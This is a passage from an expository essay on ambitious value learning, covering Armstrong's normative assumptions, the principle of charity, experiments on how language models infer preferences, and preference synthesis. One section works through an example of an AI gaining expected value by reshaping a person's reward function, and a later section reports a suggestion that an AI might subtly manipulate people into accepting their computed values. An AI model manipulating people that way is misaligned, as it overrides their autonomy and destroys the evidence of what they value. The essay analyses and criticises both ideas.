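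No observation can confirm such an assumption, so Armstrong considers it part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way of finding one that already existed. One reader thought this presupposed moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts exist independently of what people think, and saw no need to assume that. The disagreement affects whether an assumption that everybody accepts could still be false. It could be if there is a fact about what the woman in the sweet shop values, but if the assumption is a definition, people can only ask whether they are content with the values it yields.

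### Stated regret

Armstrong's first candidate assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In his example, a man has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He would say he is happy with the gift if he received the sword and unhappy if he received the iPhone.

Let α be how much more he values the sword than the iPhone. Let β be what he gains by saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" whatever he received, and let γ and δ be what he gains in addition if he received the sword or the iPhone. If he is fully rational, then

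β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.

If he is fully anti-rational, both inequalities reverse. Neither case restricts α, because he doesn't choose the gift and the learner doesn't yet have an assumption connecting his words with his feelings. The assumption about regret connects them and adds the constraint α ≥ 0.

| Gift he values more | What he wants to say about it | How he chooses his words | Consistent with the assumption |
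|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | The truth | Rationally | Yes |
| iPhone | A lie | Rationally | No |
| Sword | A lie | Anti-rationally | Yes |
| iPhone | The truth | Anti-rationally | No |

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function turns the first row into the last and the second into the third. The assumption keeps only one decomposition from each pair, which a preference for simplicity could not do. But it still allows a decomposition in which a man wants the sword, tries to lie about it and fails.

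More evidence helps once the assumption is in place. Suppose the man can also influence which gift he receives. If he tries to get the sword and later says he is happy with it, the simplest explanation is that he is rational. If he tries to avoid the sword and later says the same thing, the simplest explanation is that he is anti-rational. He might still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but such a planner is more complex, so Occam's razor now counts against it.

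Stated regret is not always accurate. The man might have received the iPhone from a beloved but formal relative, or he might be talking about a different gift. One reader imagined a "hyperregret disorder" in which a person regrets every choice, so regret reveals nothing. A designer could list the contexts in which regret is genuine, but the list would be complicated, and without it the learner again has difficulty distinguishing values from noise and bias. Armstrong thinks the assumption is somewhat useful, but that designers would have to balance it against others to avoid building an AI that merely minimizes regret.

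### Answers to questions

If regret counts as evidence, other statements might too. In the sweet shop, asking the woman would work well. She says that she wanted the sweets when she was hungry but not when she was full. A learner that believes her can rule out both the decomposition in which she is rational and always likes sweets and the one in which she is anti-rational and dislikes them, leaving only the one with the habit.

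*Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, reports that, as economists and marketers have long known, people's stated preferences often differ from their choices and tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses. In a second essay under the main title *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers the obvious remedy of training the learner on a database of statements that people have labeled as lies or partial truths. But the labels are also answers to questions. If a man's statement that he is not racist is doubtful, so is his statement that he was telling the truth. If other people supply the labels, the learner uses the biases of some people to correct those of others.

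In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Shah suggested a partial solution, which is to assume that lying about values resembles lying about facts. A learner can check statements of fact, so it could learn the signs of lying from them and look for the same signs when people talk about their values. This would not help with statements that are sincere but wrong. The campaigner against green shoes, for example, would show no signs of lying because he believes that his motive is goodness of heart.

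Sincere answers can also contradict each other, as when the pregnant woman refuses anesthetics in advance and then asks for them during labor. Shah suggested assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for cases where they don't. He was optimistic about this, but in 2018 he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. In the pregnant woman's case, the rules would have to contain the judgment that the learner was supposed to get from her answers.

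Since the order of questions can change people's answers, whoever asks the questions partly determines the result. Armstrong and Mindermann analyze an extreme form of this influence, in which an AI can make a person act as if she had a different reward function, by means that range from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Call her original reward function R, the new one R′ and the best policy for the new one π′. The AI is nearly certain that she still values R afterwards, but it gives a small probability ε to the hypothesis that her new behavior shows what she values in her new condition. If she is rational and the AI leaves her alone, it expects V*(R). If it changes her, it expects

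εV*(R′) + (1 − ε)V(π′, R).

The AI can choose R′, so it can look for something that is very easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with what she wanted before. Suppose ε is 5%, V*(R) is 50, V*(R′) is 100, and the new policy is still worth 49 by her original standard. The AI then expects 50 if it leaves her alone and about 51.6 if it changes her. Asking her leading questions would be a mild way to do this. A learner that relies on people's answers therefore needs a further assumption about which ways of getting them are legitimate.

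### Emotions and narratives

People see nothing irrational in preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, but they object when someone's behavior changes for a reason that seems irrelevant. Armstrong concludes that much of what people mean by rationality is logic plus a theory of what shouldn't matter.

He illustrates this with three versions of an experiment on anchoring. Suppose that in each version a woman offers either $10 or $15 for the same box of chocolates. In the first, she offers more after hearing a high random number. In the second, she offers more if the seller has complimented her than if he has insulted her. The third is like the second, except she knows the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first difference a bias, the third perfectly rational and the second something in between, even though she offers the same two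 amounts in every version.

His proposed explanation is that people tell stories about themselves in which a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, account for most of what they care about. These stories include insults and public humiliation but not random numbers. A learner that assumed this could reject the decomposition in which the woman values chocolates $5 more after hearing a high number, and keep the one in which she values not rewarding an insult in public.

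Logic alone doesn't justify this choice, since a person might enjoy anchoring just as she might enjoy haggling. As one reader pointed out, anchoring is a bias because it isn't the sort of thing people care about, and a formal version of that claim would have to come from psychology.

Armstrong would have people first choose the emotions and narratives they consider important and train an AI to recognize them. The AI would then use these categories to interpret people's answers and to ask questions. He admits that the training labels are also human answers, but expects better results than if the AI had to find its own categories. That is plausible, since the categories give the learner something to look for, but the essay includes no experiment to support it. Narratives can also mislead. The campaigner has a strong emotion and a flattering story about it, so this assumption would protect his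 campaign. The AI might also dismiss someone's odd but sincere preference as a "quirk" because the person has no story to explain it. Armstrong says that people's narratives are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

### Reading the brain

Everything a person says is part of her policy, so a learner that relies only on speech still has to choose between decompositions that predict the same words. An earlier form of the poker example, which Xavier O'Rourke devised and Armstrong presents in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, shows how serious this problem can be. Alice again wants either to win money or to please Bob by losing. She can fold or call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing cards.

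| | Believes she has the better hand | Believes Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

Whether she calls or folds, the learner can rule out two combinations of belief and desire, but it cannot rule out either desire. Her play in other hands may not help, because if she wants Bob, she may have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help either, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about both poker and attraction. One reader added that she might not know what she wants. If she ends up with Bob, she may decide afterwards that she had wanted him all along.

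More actions, such as raising the bet, would probably distinguish these four combinations. But Armstrong points out that a more realistic learner would also have to consider more possible beliefs and motives, such as a wish for both Bob and the money. It is therefore unclear whether realism makes the problem easier.

Evidence from inside the brain escapes the theorem about behavior, as Alice's two possible algorithms showed, but somebody still has to interpret it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong gives Alice an algorithm that combines two numbers:

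P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂.

The first number, h₁, depends on her cards and those on the table. The second, h₂, depends on Bob's manner, and in this example it falls as he looks more confident. The weight a determines how much each counts. Let P be her chance of winning. If Alice calls when P is above 0.5, she is trying to win money, and if she calls when P is below 0.5, she is trying to lose.

That "if" is the problem of symbol grounding, or what makes a symbol inside a system stand for something outside it. The meaning of h₁ seems clear, since it rises whenever Alice's cards improve, but the meaning of h₂ is less clear. A low h₂ means that she expects to lose if she thinks confidence is a sign of good cards, but that she expects to win if she thinks Bob is bluffing. In the second case, if she folds because h₂ is low, she is trying to lose, although the algorithm has not changed.

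Armstrong would look at how h₂ changes with experience. If Bob looks confident, reveals a strong hand, and h₂ is lower the next time he looks confident, that would be a reason to interpret h₂ as Alice's estimate of her chance of winning. It would be another reason if h₂ also rose when her own cards were better. Both tests assume that Alice learns competently, but a bad learner can look like someone with the opposite goal. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice choose "dolphin". Her mental map of Bob's word associations puts "New York" closest to "aquatic", and each correction makes the map worse. She may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or she may have a good model and be trying to lose.

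Armstrong would decide this by looking at the rest of her mind. If the map belongs to a larger model that becomes active whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, and it works like a word map in other situations, then it probably represents Bob's associations and she is trying to win. He argues that when a system's internal structure is rich enough and connects well with the world, only a few interpretations make sense. He adds that brain scans such as functional MRI can show, to some extent, how the brain handles particular concepts and images. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that internal variables could mean anything, but connections to the world mainly show what a representation is about. A scan might identify the woman's craving for sweets and show that it caused the purchase, without showing whether the craving is one of her values or an obstacle to them.

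Artificial agents are easier to study in this way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated a language-model agent's beliefs from its internal activations and its own reports, and used IRL to infer its preferences from its behavior. The agent moved through a simple grid world where the researchers knew the best actions and could alter both the agent's written reasoning and its internal representations. A learner studying a human brain can rarely intervene so precisely and does not know the best actions for a human life.

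### The principle of charity

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people who understand one another must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A discussion below Shah's essay offers a possible example. A reader imagined hearing that one business owner was maximizing profit while another was "anti-optimising for negative profit", and doubted that the two differed in any relevant way. Shah replied that he would disbelieve the second description because he has a strong prior that people pursue things they want.

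Philosophers had considered a similar problem long before. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists Donald Davidson's 1973 work among the seminal studies on attributing goals to agents. Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Which sentences the speaker accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what she believes, just as a person's actions depend on both her reward function and her planner. If the speaker accepts a sentence whenever it rains, it may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the weather is dry, in which case she is wrong every time.

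Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings of the speaker's words from there. Davidson thought that interpretation could not begin without this assumption, so he did not treat it as a guess that later evidence might overturn. Like Armstrong's normative assumptions, it is not inferred from observation.

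The principle of charity rules out the anti-rational decompositions, in which a person fails at almost everything she attempts, but it handles the other degenerate ones less well. If charity only means finding people as rational as possible, the most charitable theory of the woman in the sweet shop is that she values whatever she does at the moment she does it, including the purchase she regretted. To avoid this, the interpreter must also assume that she values the kinds of things the interpreter could understand somebody valuing. The principle then depends on the two being alike, which people can usually take for granted with one another but the designers of an AI cannot.

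Another reader of Shah's essay hypothesized that people understand others by simulating them on a very similar brain, and have more trouble with people whose brains work unusually. If people rely mainly on simulation rather than on a principle that designers might be able to write down, an AI may need something close to a human mind to make the same judgments.

### What language models assume about people

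A language model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people blame one another, make excuses, express regret and explain actions, so it might already contain the assumptions that nobody has managed to write down. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

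In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, for example $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability).

In the second task, the models inferred preferences from choices. Someone chooses one of several groups of candies, and the chosen group always includes candy X. Choosing X over A and B together suggests a stronger liking for X than taking X when nothing else is available. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The models compared all 1,081 pairs of these choices, and Liu and colleagues turned the results into rankings. The table gives the correlations for people and for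 GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People's choices and the gamble with the higher expected value | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and the gamble with the higher expected value | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices | 0.61 |
| People's rankings of the candy choices and those of a rational model | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o's rankings of the candy choices and people's rankings | 0.97 |

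GPT-4o predicted that people would choose much more rationally than they do. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had chosen. Yet when it inferred preferences from choices, it agreed with people almost perfectly, because people also treat others as rational when interpreting their choices. The agreement was weaker when the choices involved electric shocks instead of candies (0.87), and much weaker when the model answered without reasoning first (0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks).

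People therefore seem to apply something like the principle of charity, and GPT-4o reproduced it. This helps a designer who wants a model to share human assumptions, but those assumptions are partly false. Suppose a woman takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. A learner that assumes she always picks the option with the highest expected value to her will conclude that she places little value on the extra money or dislikes gambling for its own sake. If her caution was an error, the learner will have mistaken it for one of her values, and it might turn down good bets on her behalf for the rest of her life.

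The choices in the candy experiment gave no sign of temptation, habit or ignorance, so the experiment doesn't show that people or models overlook mistakes when there are such signs. When Evans and colleagues gave people signs of this kind, the people readily explained a trip to the donut store as giving in to temptation. Liu and colleagues also couldn't say whose inferences about the candies were correct, because they compared rankings with other rankings and not with anyone's known tastes.

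Later tests cover other parts of the problem:

- *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model suggest which restaurants an agent might prefer and judge how likely each preference would make its movements. The method then works backwards to the preference, and the researchers compared its answers with those of an exact Bayesian calculation.
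- In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models had to discover what users wanted but had not said, with another language model playing the user. They generally could, but their success varied greatly from task to task.
- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make her indifferent to exchanging the items. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' judgments.

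An unstated preference is easier to discover than one that a bias has distorted, because the user's answers still give evidence of it. Ford and colleagues' result is the most troublesome for ambitious value learning, which must produce a single utility function. The inconsistency may partly reflect the human text the models learned from, but a learner would still have to decide which conflicting judgments to believe.

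Inferring preferences also requires inferring beliefs, as Fred's request for box A showed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that GPT-4 matched people on standard tests of false belief, but that models did not always pass reworded versions. In one of these, a bag is transparent, so a person can see its contents regardless of the label. GPT-4 is now old, and these results don't show how current models would do.

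Models also don't seem to choose in quite the way people do, which matters if people understand one another by simulation. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the context suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat, as when it suggested a practical purchase. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory the study tested, this is because the context makes them care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned before answering consistently maximized expected gains unless instructed otherwise. A model that judged people by what it would do itself could therefore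 predict a purchase correctly but misjudge the reason for it, or expect people to be more rational than they are.

### Agreement about mistakes

Some researchers already use a language model to judge which human choices are mistakes. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the model's estimate D of the probability that a bias affected a judgment determines the rationality parameter:

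β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. One of the test questions describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A judgment of that kind should get a high D and count for little in training.

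The researchers simulated people who gave the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two benchmarks, a model trained on these answers with a fixed β answered correctly only 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which its accuracy was close to chance.

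This shows that a language model can supply useful assumptions about human error, but the researchers supplied some too. The benchmarks came with correct answers, and for each bias the researchers used 20 labeled examples to check whether the judge was systematically wrong. If it was, they reversed its verdicts. Without the labels, the judge could not detect that its verdicts were backwards, and a person's values differ from their opposite by the same kind of reversal.

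The paper acknowledges that letting a model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. It argues that the method does this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defense is convincing for the Linda problem, because the laws of probability determine the right answer, but no such law determines whether the woman should have bought the sweets.

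For questions of that kind, researchers can usually measure only agreement. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people in a society nearly agree on what value words mean but differ in how much weight they give to each value. People choose which of two courses of action better fits a given value, and the algorithm uses their choices to learn one shared scale for each value. Its measure of success is "coherence", which is one minus the average share of comparisons on which an individual disagrees with the shared scale. A coherence of 1 would mean that the scale reproduced every individual's judgments, but those judgments could all reflect the same prejudice about what the word meant.

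A language model that perfectly predicted human judgments about mistakes would still be very useful. It could be used to reject the absurd decompositions that simplicity allows, and to flag when most people would consider an AI's interpretation of somebody perverse. But on contested cases it would give only the split in opinion or the majority view. Suppose it correctly predicts that seven people in ten would hold the woman in labor to the plan she made in advance. An AI attending the birth would still need to know whether those seven are right about her, which neither their number nor the accuracy of the prediction establishes.

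## Moving from present preferences to values endorsed on reflection

Even if a learner identified which judges were right about the woman in labor, and about every other choice she has made, it would have learned only what she values today. Ambitious value learning must also identify the values she would endorse after adequate information and thought, because an AI needs these to plan for the far future.

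Her present preferences leave much of that future open. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought that only the last was really hard to deal with. Suppose a country elects a dubious leader who starts to behave like an authoritarian. A citizen could see this as tyranny, which she should resist, or as an ordinary misfortune of democracy, which she should put up with until the next election. The situation has features of both, and she has no preference about it yet because she has never considered it. Which view she forms may depend on what she hears first.

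In stranger situations, people's existing concepts no longer fit. Armstrong imagined somebody breeding a subspecies of humans who want very strongly to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. People normally judge slavery on the assumptions that it rests on coercion and that what people want is close to what they enjoy. Neither is true here, so their feelings about the case conflict. An AI that could create vast numbers of minds and reshape human bodies would produce many situations like this. Armstrong thinks the world of Star Trek would not, because its writers built every dilemma from concepts that their viewers already had.

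Values also change with experience. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list several ways this happens. People learn new facts, discover what they enjoy, get used to what is available, and sometimes change themselves on purpose, as when someone practices an art to appreciate it better. The designers of a learner that recorded a person's values on one day would need a reason for choosing that day.

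### Watching people live other lives

Shah's idealized experiment offers one way to move from present preferences to values endorsed on reflection, because the learner could use simulated environments to observe how a person responds to situations she has never faced. But the objection that different lives produce different values applies even if she keeps her real memories, because years spent in a simulation are also experiences that could change her values.

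One reader replied that the AI could learn in two stages. It would first learn only how a person currently wants her life to go while she works out what she values. She might ask for a safe and supportive place to think, talk to other people and solve philosophical problems, where the AI helps and protects her but doesn't push her strongly in any direction. The AI would then work out which future lives fit that description and learn her full utility function from those lives alone.

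The preferences from the first stage serve as interim values. They only have to govern a period of reflection, so they can leave population ethics and the distant future undecided. This makes them much easier to learn than a full utility function.

Shah answered that the proposal still contains a mistake model. It treats anything a person does as a possible mistake, except what she says about how she wants her life to go. He thought this was better than most mistake models and might work, but could still be false. For example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, yet they might have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. The reader conceded this, and admitted to wanting autonomy only because there was no safe way to let an AI make such arguments. Shah agreed that the proposal would not recover the true utility function, but thought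 it might come close enough for a great future.

The designer also has to decide how long the reflection lasts and what to do if reflecting in different lives leads to different values. Suppose the woman would be equally happy to reflect in a monastery or at a university, but would come out of the monastery caring mostly about animals and out of the university caring mostly about art. Both lives are acceptable by her interim values, but those values don't determine which result the AI should use or how it should average the two.

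In the thought experiment, the computer only simulates the reflection. If real people had to live through it, someone would have to keep the world safe in the meantime. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, doesn't object to such a period in principle but sees a chicken-and-egg problem. An AI that takes control and stops anyone else from taking it back must already be aligned. Otherwise the plan amounts to giving a few people control of something very powerful and hoping for the best.

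London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, argue formally that reflecting before acting is worth the delay. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. Sharing it looks like a pure conflict, since more for one means less for the other. On reflection, the arborist realizes that he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that she mainly wants the rind, so sharing the orange turns out to include an option that suits both better than an ordinary split.

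Their theorem for a single person concerns an option A that looks best at present and that reflection would divide into two more specific versions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she would then give to the two versions, and q the probability she would give to the first if she chose A without specifying which. Her present value for A should equal the average she expects to find:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

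If the baker thinks the two versions of sharing the orange might differ in value, she should expect to gain by reflecting, because she can then choose the better version instead of accepting the average. For example, if the versions are equally likely and worth 8 and 2 to her, sharing is worth 5 on average, but telling them apart lets her choose the one worth 8. When reflection takes time or effort and each step helps less than the last, she should continue until the expected gain from the next step no longer justifies the time or effort.

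The theorem supports an interim period only for a mild kind of reflection, in which people specify more exactly what they already endorse. London and Mohseni exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences. They also measure the gain by the values a person has after reflecting, which assumes that those are the values to trust. The woman who might leave the monastery or the university with different values has no assurance that she should trust the values either life would give her.

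### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's 2019 agenda stays much closer to a person's present preferences. It describes how to combine the preferences someone holds at roughly one moment into a single utility function. Armstrong gave this approach a 10% chance of working and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

The building blocks are partial preferences. These are comparisons a person makes, in her mental model of a small part of the world, between two situations that differ in one respect. For example, she may prefer going to the cinema with a particular friend to going without him. Her model contains only the film, herself and the friend. Because these models are inside her head, the theorem that behavior fits any reward function does not apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that treating such judgments as her preferences is a normative assumption.

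A person has very few of these comparisons in mind at any moment, so the agenda also includes those she would make if something brief, such as a question or an email, led her to think about a subject. Armstrong calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he requires each prompt to be short and the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week, so that the questioning changes her as little as possible. The subject can still be new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a tribe of them today. Armstrong describes this as a "minimum extrapolation" and a first tentative step of CEV, since she judges an unfamiliar problem as she is now, not as she would if she were smarter.

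When a reader asked whether such hypothetical questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that the person might have made differently on another day, Armstrong said they do a bit of both. His own example leaves much for the designer to decide. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) imagines asking someone many times what she would pay for a small violin. Her answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the question truthfully describes the violin as handmade. The designer could take the average, give the evening answers more weight because there are fewer of them, or decide that her morning, midday or evening self represents her best. Someone also has to decide whether she really cares about handmade things or merely likes the sound of the word.

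Armstrong says that in practice one could ask only one or two of these questions before her attitude to the violin changed and spoiled the later answers. A reader asked why the later answers should be considered the spoiled ones, since people usually think that opinions improve with thought. This is a serious objection to using the agenda as a substitute for CEV, because a long talk might lead the man bent on revenge to give it up, and a one-step hypothetical rules out long talks.

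The next step is to group similar comparisons and extend them to every possible world. One reader doubted that machine learning could do this. He valued positive conscious experiences, but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. He pointed out that people try to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so an AI might have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet extend the comparisons this far, and classified the problem as symbol grounding.

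The comparisons then have to become one function. Each has a weight, which says how strongly the person feels about it. Suppose comparison i ranks outcome Hᵢ above outcome Gᵢ with weight wᵢ. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, the combined function U is the one that minimizes

Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − [U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)])².

The weight appears twice. Inside the brackets, it sets how far apart the two outcomes should be, and outside them, it sets how much it matters to get that distance right. Armstrong argues that these are separate in principle but usually go together in people.

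*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot has three preferences about each kind of object, with these weights:

| Comparison | Red cubes | Blue eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

The weights for cubes don't add up. Going from the wrong bin to the floor and from there to the right bin should be worth 12 + 12 = 24, but the direct comparison says 20. Let a cube on the floor be worth 0, a cube in the right bin x, and a cube in the wrong bin −x. The formula then gives

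x = (20² + 12²) / (2 × 20 + 12) ≈ 10.46,

which is a compromise between the 10 that the first comparison implies and the 12 that the others imply. The same calculation for eggs gives 8.60.

The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference changes the weights of the preferences below it, so every weight for cubes falls by 1 and every weight for eggs rises by 1. The values become 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, so the robot still cares slightly more about cubes. It would treat the two equally only if the meta-preference had a weight of at least 1.5.

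A meta-preference can also reverse a conclusion. Take the woman in the sweet shop on an occasion when she is full. Suppose her craving favors buying with a weight of 3, and her wish to eat well favors leaving with a weight of 2. The formula makes buying worth

(3 × 3 − 2 × 2) / (3 + 2) = +1

compared with leaving. Now suppose she also wishes, with a weight of 2, that cravings didn't decide what she eats. This reduces the craving's weight to 1, and buying is then worth

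(1 × 1 − 2 × 2) / (1 + 2) = −1.

An AI shopping for her would buy the sweets in the first case and leave them in the second. The result depends both on the strength of her wish and on Armstrong's rule that a meta-preference subtracts its weight. If the same wish took a quarter off the craving's weight instead, buying would be worth +0.25, and the AI would buy the sweets even though she wishes she didn't want them.

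People can also have preferences about the method of synthesis. The robot might want uncertain comparisons to count for less. Armstrong lets such a wish modify the method, but the designer must first specify how much weight the standard method gets against it. He would accept a wish for simple preferences to count for more, but not a wish for the final function to be simple. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it, and the agenda does not solve how to handle meta-preferences that refer to themselves.

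Where a person has no opinion, the method uses the designer's defaults, which can produce odd results. The robot thinks it is bad for an egg to move along the conveyor belt toward the exit, but has no view on whether the belt is better or worse than the floor, so the method gives the belt and the floor the same average value. As a result, an egg at the start of the belt is worth +2, although nothing in the robot's preferences favors putting it there.

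The agenda makes several other choices on the person's behalf:

- It gives less weight to her judgments about extreme situations, even if she is completely certain of them.
- It adds up preferences about the world but combines preferences about her own identity more cautiously, so that none of them loses too much.
- It puts preferences on a common scale by giving the best possible outcome a value of 1 and the average outcome a value of 0. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no intrinsically good way of doing this.

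He defends the defaults by arguing that any method has to make many choices, so it is better to write them down where others can see them. A person with strong meta-preferences can override many of the defaults.

### Stopping short of reflective equilibrium

In the agenda, Armstrong deliberately avoids looking for the values a person would hold in reflective equilibrium, after reflecting until her preferences and meta-preferences agreed. He objects that the resulting values are judged only by their own standards, so they can be consistent and still be arbitrarily far from where the person started. He illustrates this with a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each new version extends his compassion further, until he values insects as much as humans, and then rocks. The last version removes humanity because of the damage people can do to mountains.

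Armstrong also points out that the easiest way to reach equilibrium is to have very simple preferences, or none. If very different people all arrived at similar values, he would suspect that the process had thrown away most of what they cared about. Someone who believes in moral facts could draw the opposite conclusion, since people discovering the same truth would be expected to agree. CEV depends on some agreement between people's extrapolated wishes, so this dispute affects whether its "coherence" should be seen as a success or a warning.

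The drawback of staying close to the present person is that the synthesis corrects his false beliefs but not his bad values. If somebody wants to date a particular person because he expects it to make him happy and respected, the AI will aim for happiness and respect, and will steer him away if he is wrong about the relationship. But a bigot's utility function will be bigoted unless his own meta-preferences count against it. Armstrong and Yudkowsky would probably reach the same verdict on Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred lacked that belief, their verdicts would differ.

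People also want to keep growing morally, which is hard to reconcile with a function that is supposed to stay fixed. The function could include a gradual shift toward less selfish values, but Armstrong considers this a cheat because the destination is known in advance. He is also especially worried that people would probably reject any account of their values simply because a computer gave it to them. He suggests involving them in building it. More troublingly, he also suggests that if the function seems safe, the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. One reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation might rebel and would trust the AI less. If the AI did manipulate them, their later agreement would be no evidence that the function was right.

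### Carrying concepts into new situations

The agenda would have an AI be wary of futures in which human concepts stop working. In his later work, Armstrong tries to extend the concepts to those futures. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* calls the breakdown "model splintering", which happens when an AI's picture of the world changes and the features that defined its goal no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal to the new picture.

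Physics has examples where this went well. Relativity changed the concept of energy, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. In other cases an old concept has more than one successor. The idea behind "It feels hot today" led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how people sense heat, which are different things.

Armstrong's example for AI uses pictures of people. The smiling ones are labeled "happy" and the others "sad", and the AI is rewarded for the happy pictures. As long as face and text always agree, it doesn't matter which one the AI goes by. Once it can change the text, it could write "happy" on a picture of someone miserable. An AI that extrapolates its concepts should then notice that the two features no longer always agree and produce several candidates for what its reward might have meant, including one that rewards smiles and another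 that rewards the word.

Even listing the candidates requires judgment. In a simpler test, each image shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones, and the AI learns to label them "zero" and "one". A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to tell the images apart, so there are really hundreds of features. Armstrong's group found that new images without labels could show which features matter. If the AI sees many images with a zero above a one, it should consider the upper and lower digits as rival meanings of the label. If it sees digits made of mismatched halves, it should consider other features. The AI can use the new images to identify possible meanings, but it needs other information to choose the intended one.

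A person can easily supply that answer for pictures, but it is much harder for values. Armstrong's favorite success is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he sees as relatively straight, though it went well beyond what its writers intended. The example shows that people can extend a moral concept well, but the people who call it a success live after the change. The writers of the declaration might have judged it differently, and an AI extrapolating their values at the time would have had to decide whether to listen to them.

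Armstrong lists several ways in which an AI could choose between candidates. It could:

- rely on human feedback, or on an idealized version of that feedback;
- take the likeliest candidate at each step;
- extend people's everyday values first and then fit them to their meta-preferences;
- start from the meta-preferences and make the everyday values fit them.

He does not know which is best, and expects some of them to fail immediately. The order could matter a great deal in the case of the willing slaves. An AI that began with everyday objections to coercion might find nothing wrong, because nobody is forced to do anything. If it began instead with the wish that nobody's desires should be designed for somebody else's benefit, it would object to breeding such people at all.

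Some mathematics exists for comparing old and new pictures of the world, but Armstrong considers it too general to settle such questions. It is easy to construct toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, because there are too many options and the consequences of a bad choice are too severe. He thinks extending human values is more an experimental problem than a theoretical one.

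### Whether there are endorsed values to find

An experiment needs some way to recognize success, but Steiner denies that there is a set of true values to compare the result with. He argues that people are physical systems and have preferences only under some simplified description of them. A person's values are therefore in the AI's model of her, not in her atoms. Once designers have chosen a model and a way of learning from it, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against.

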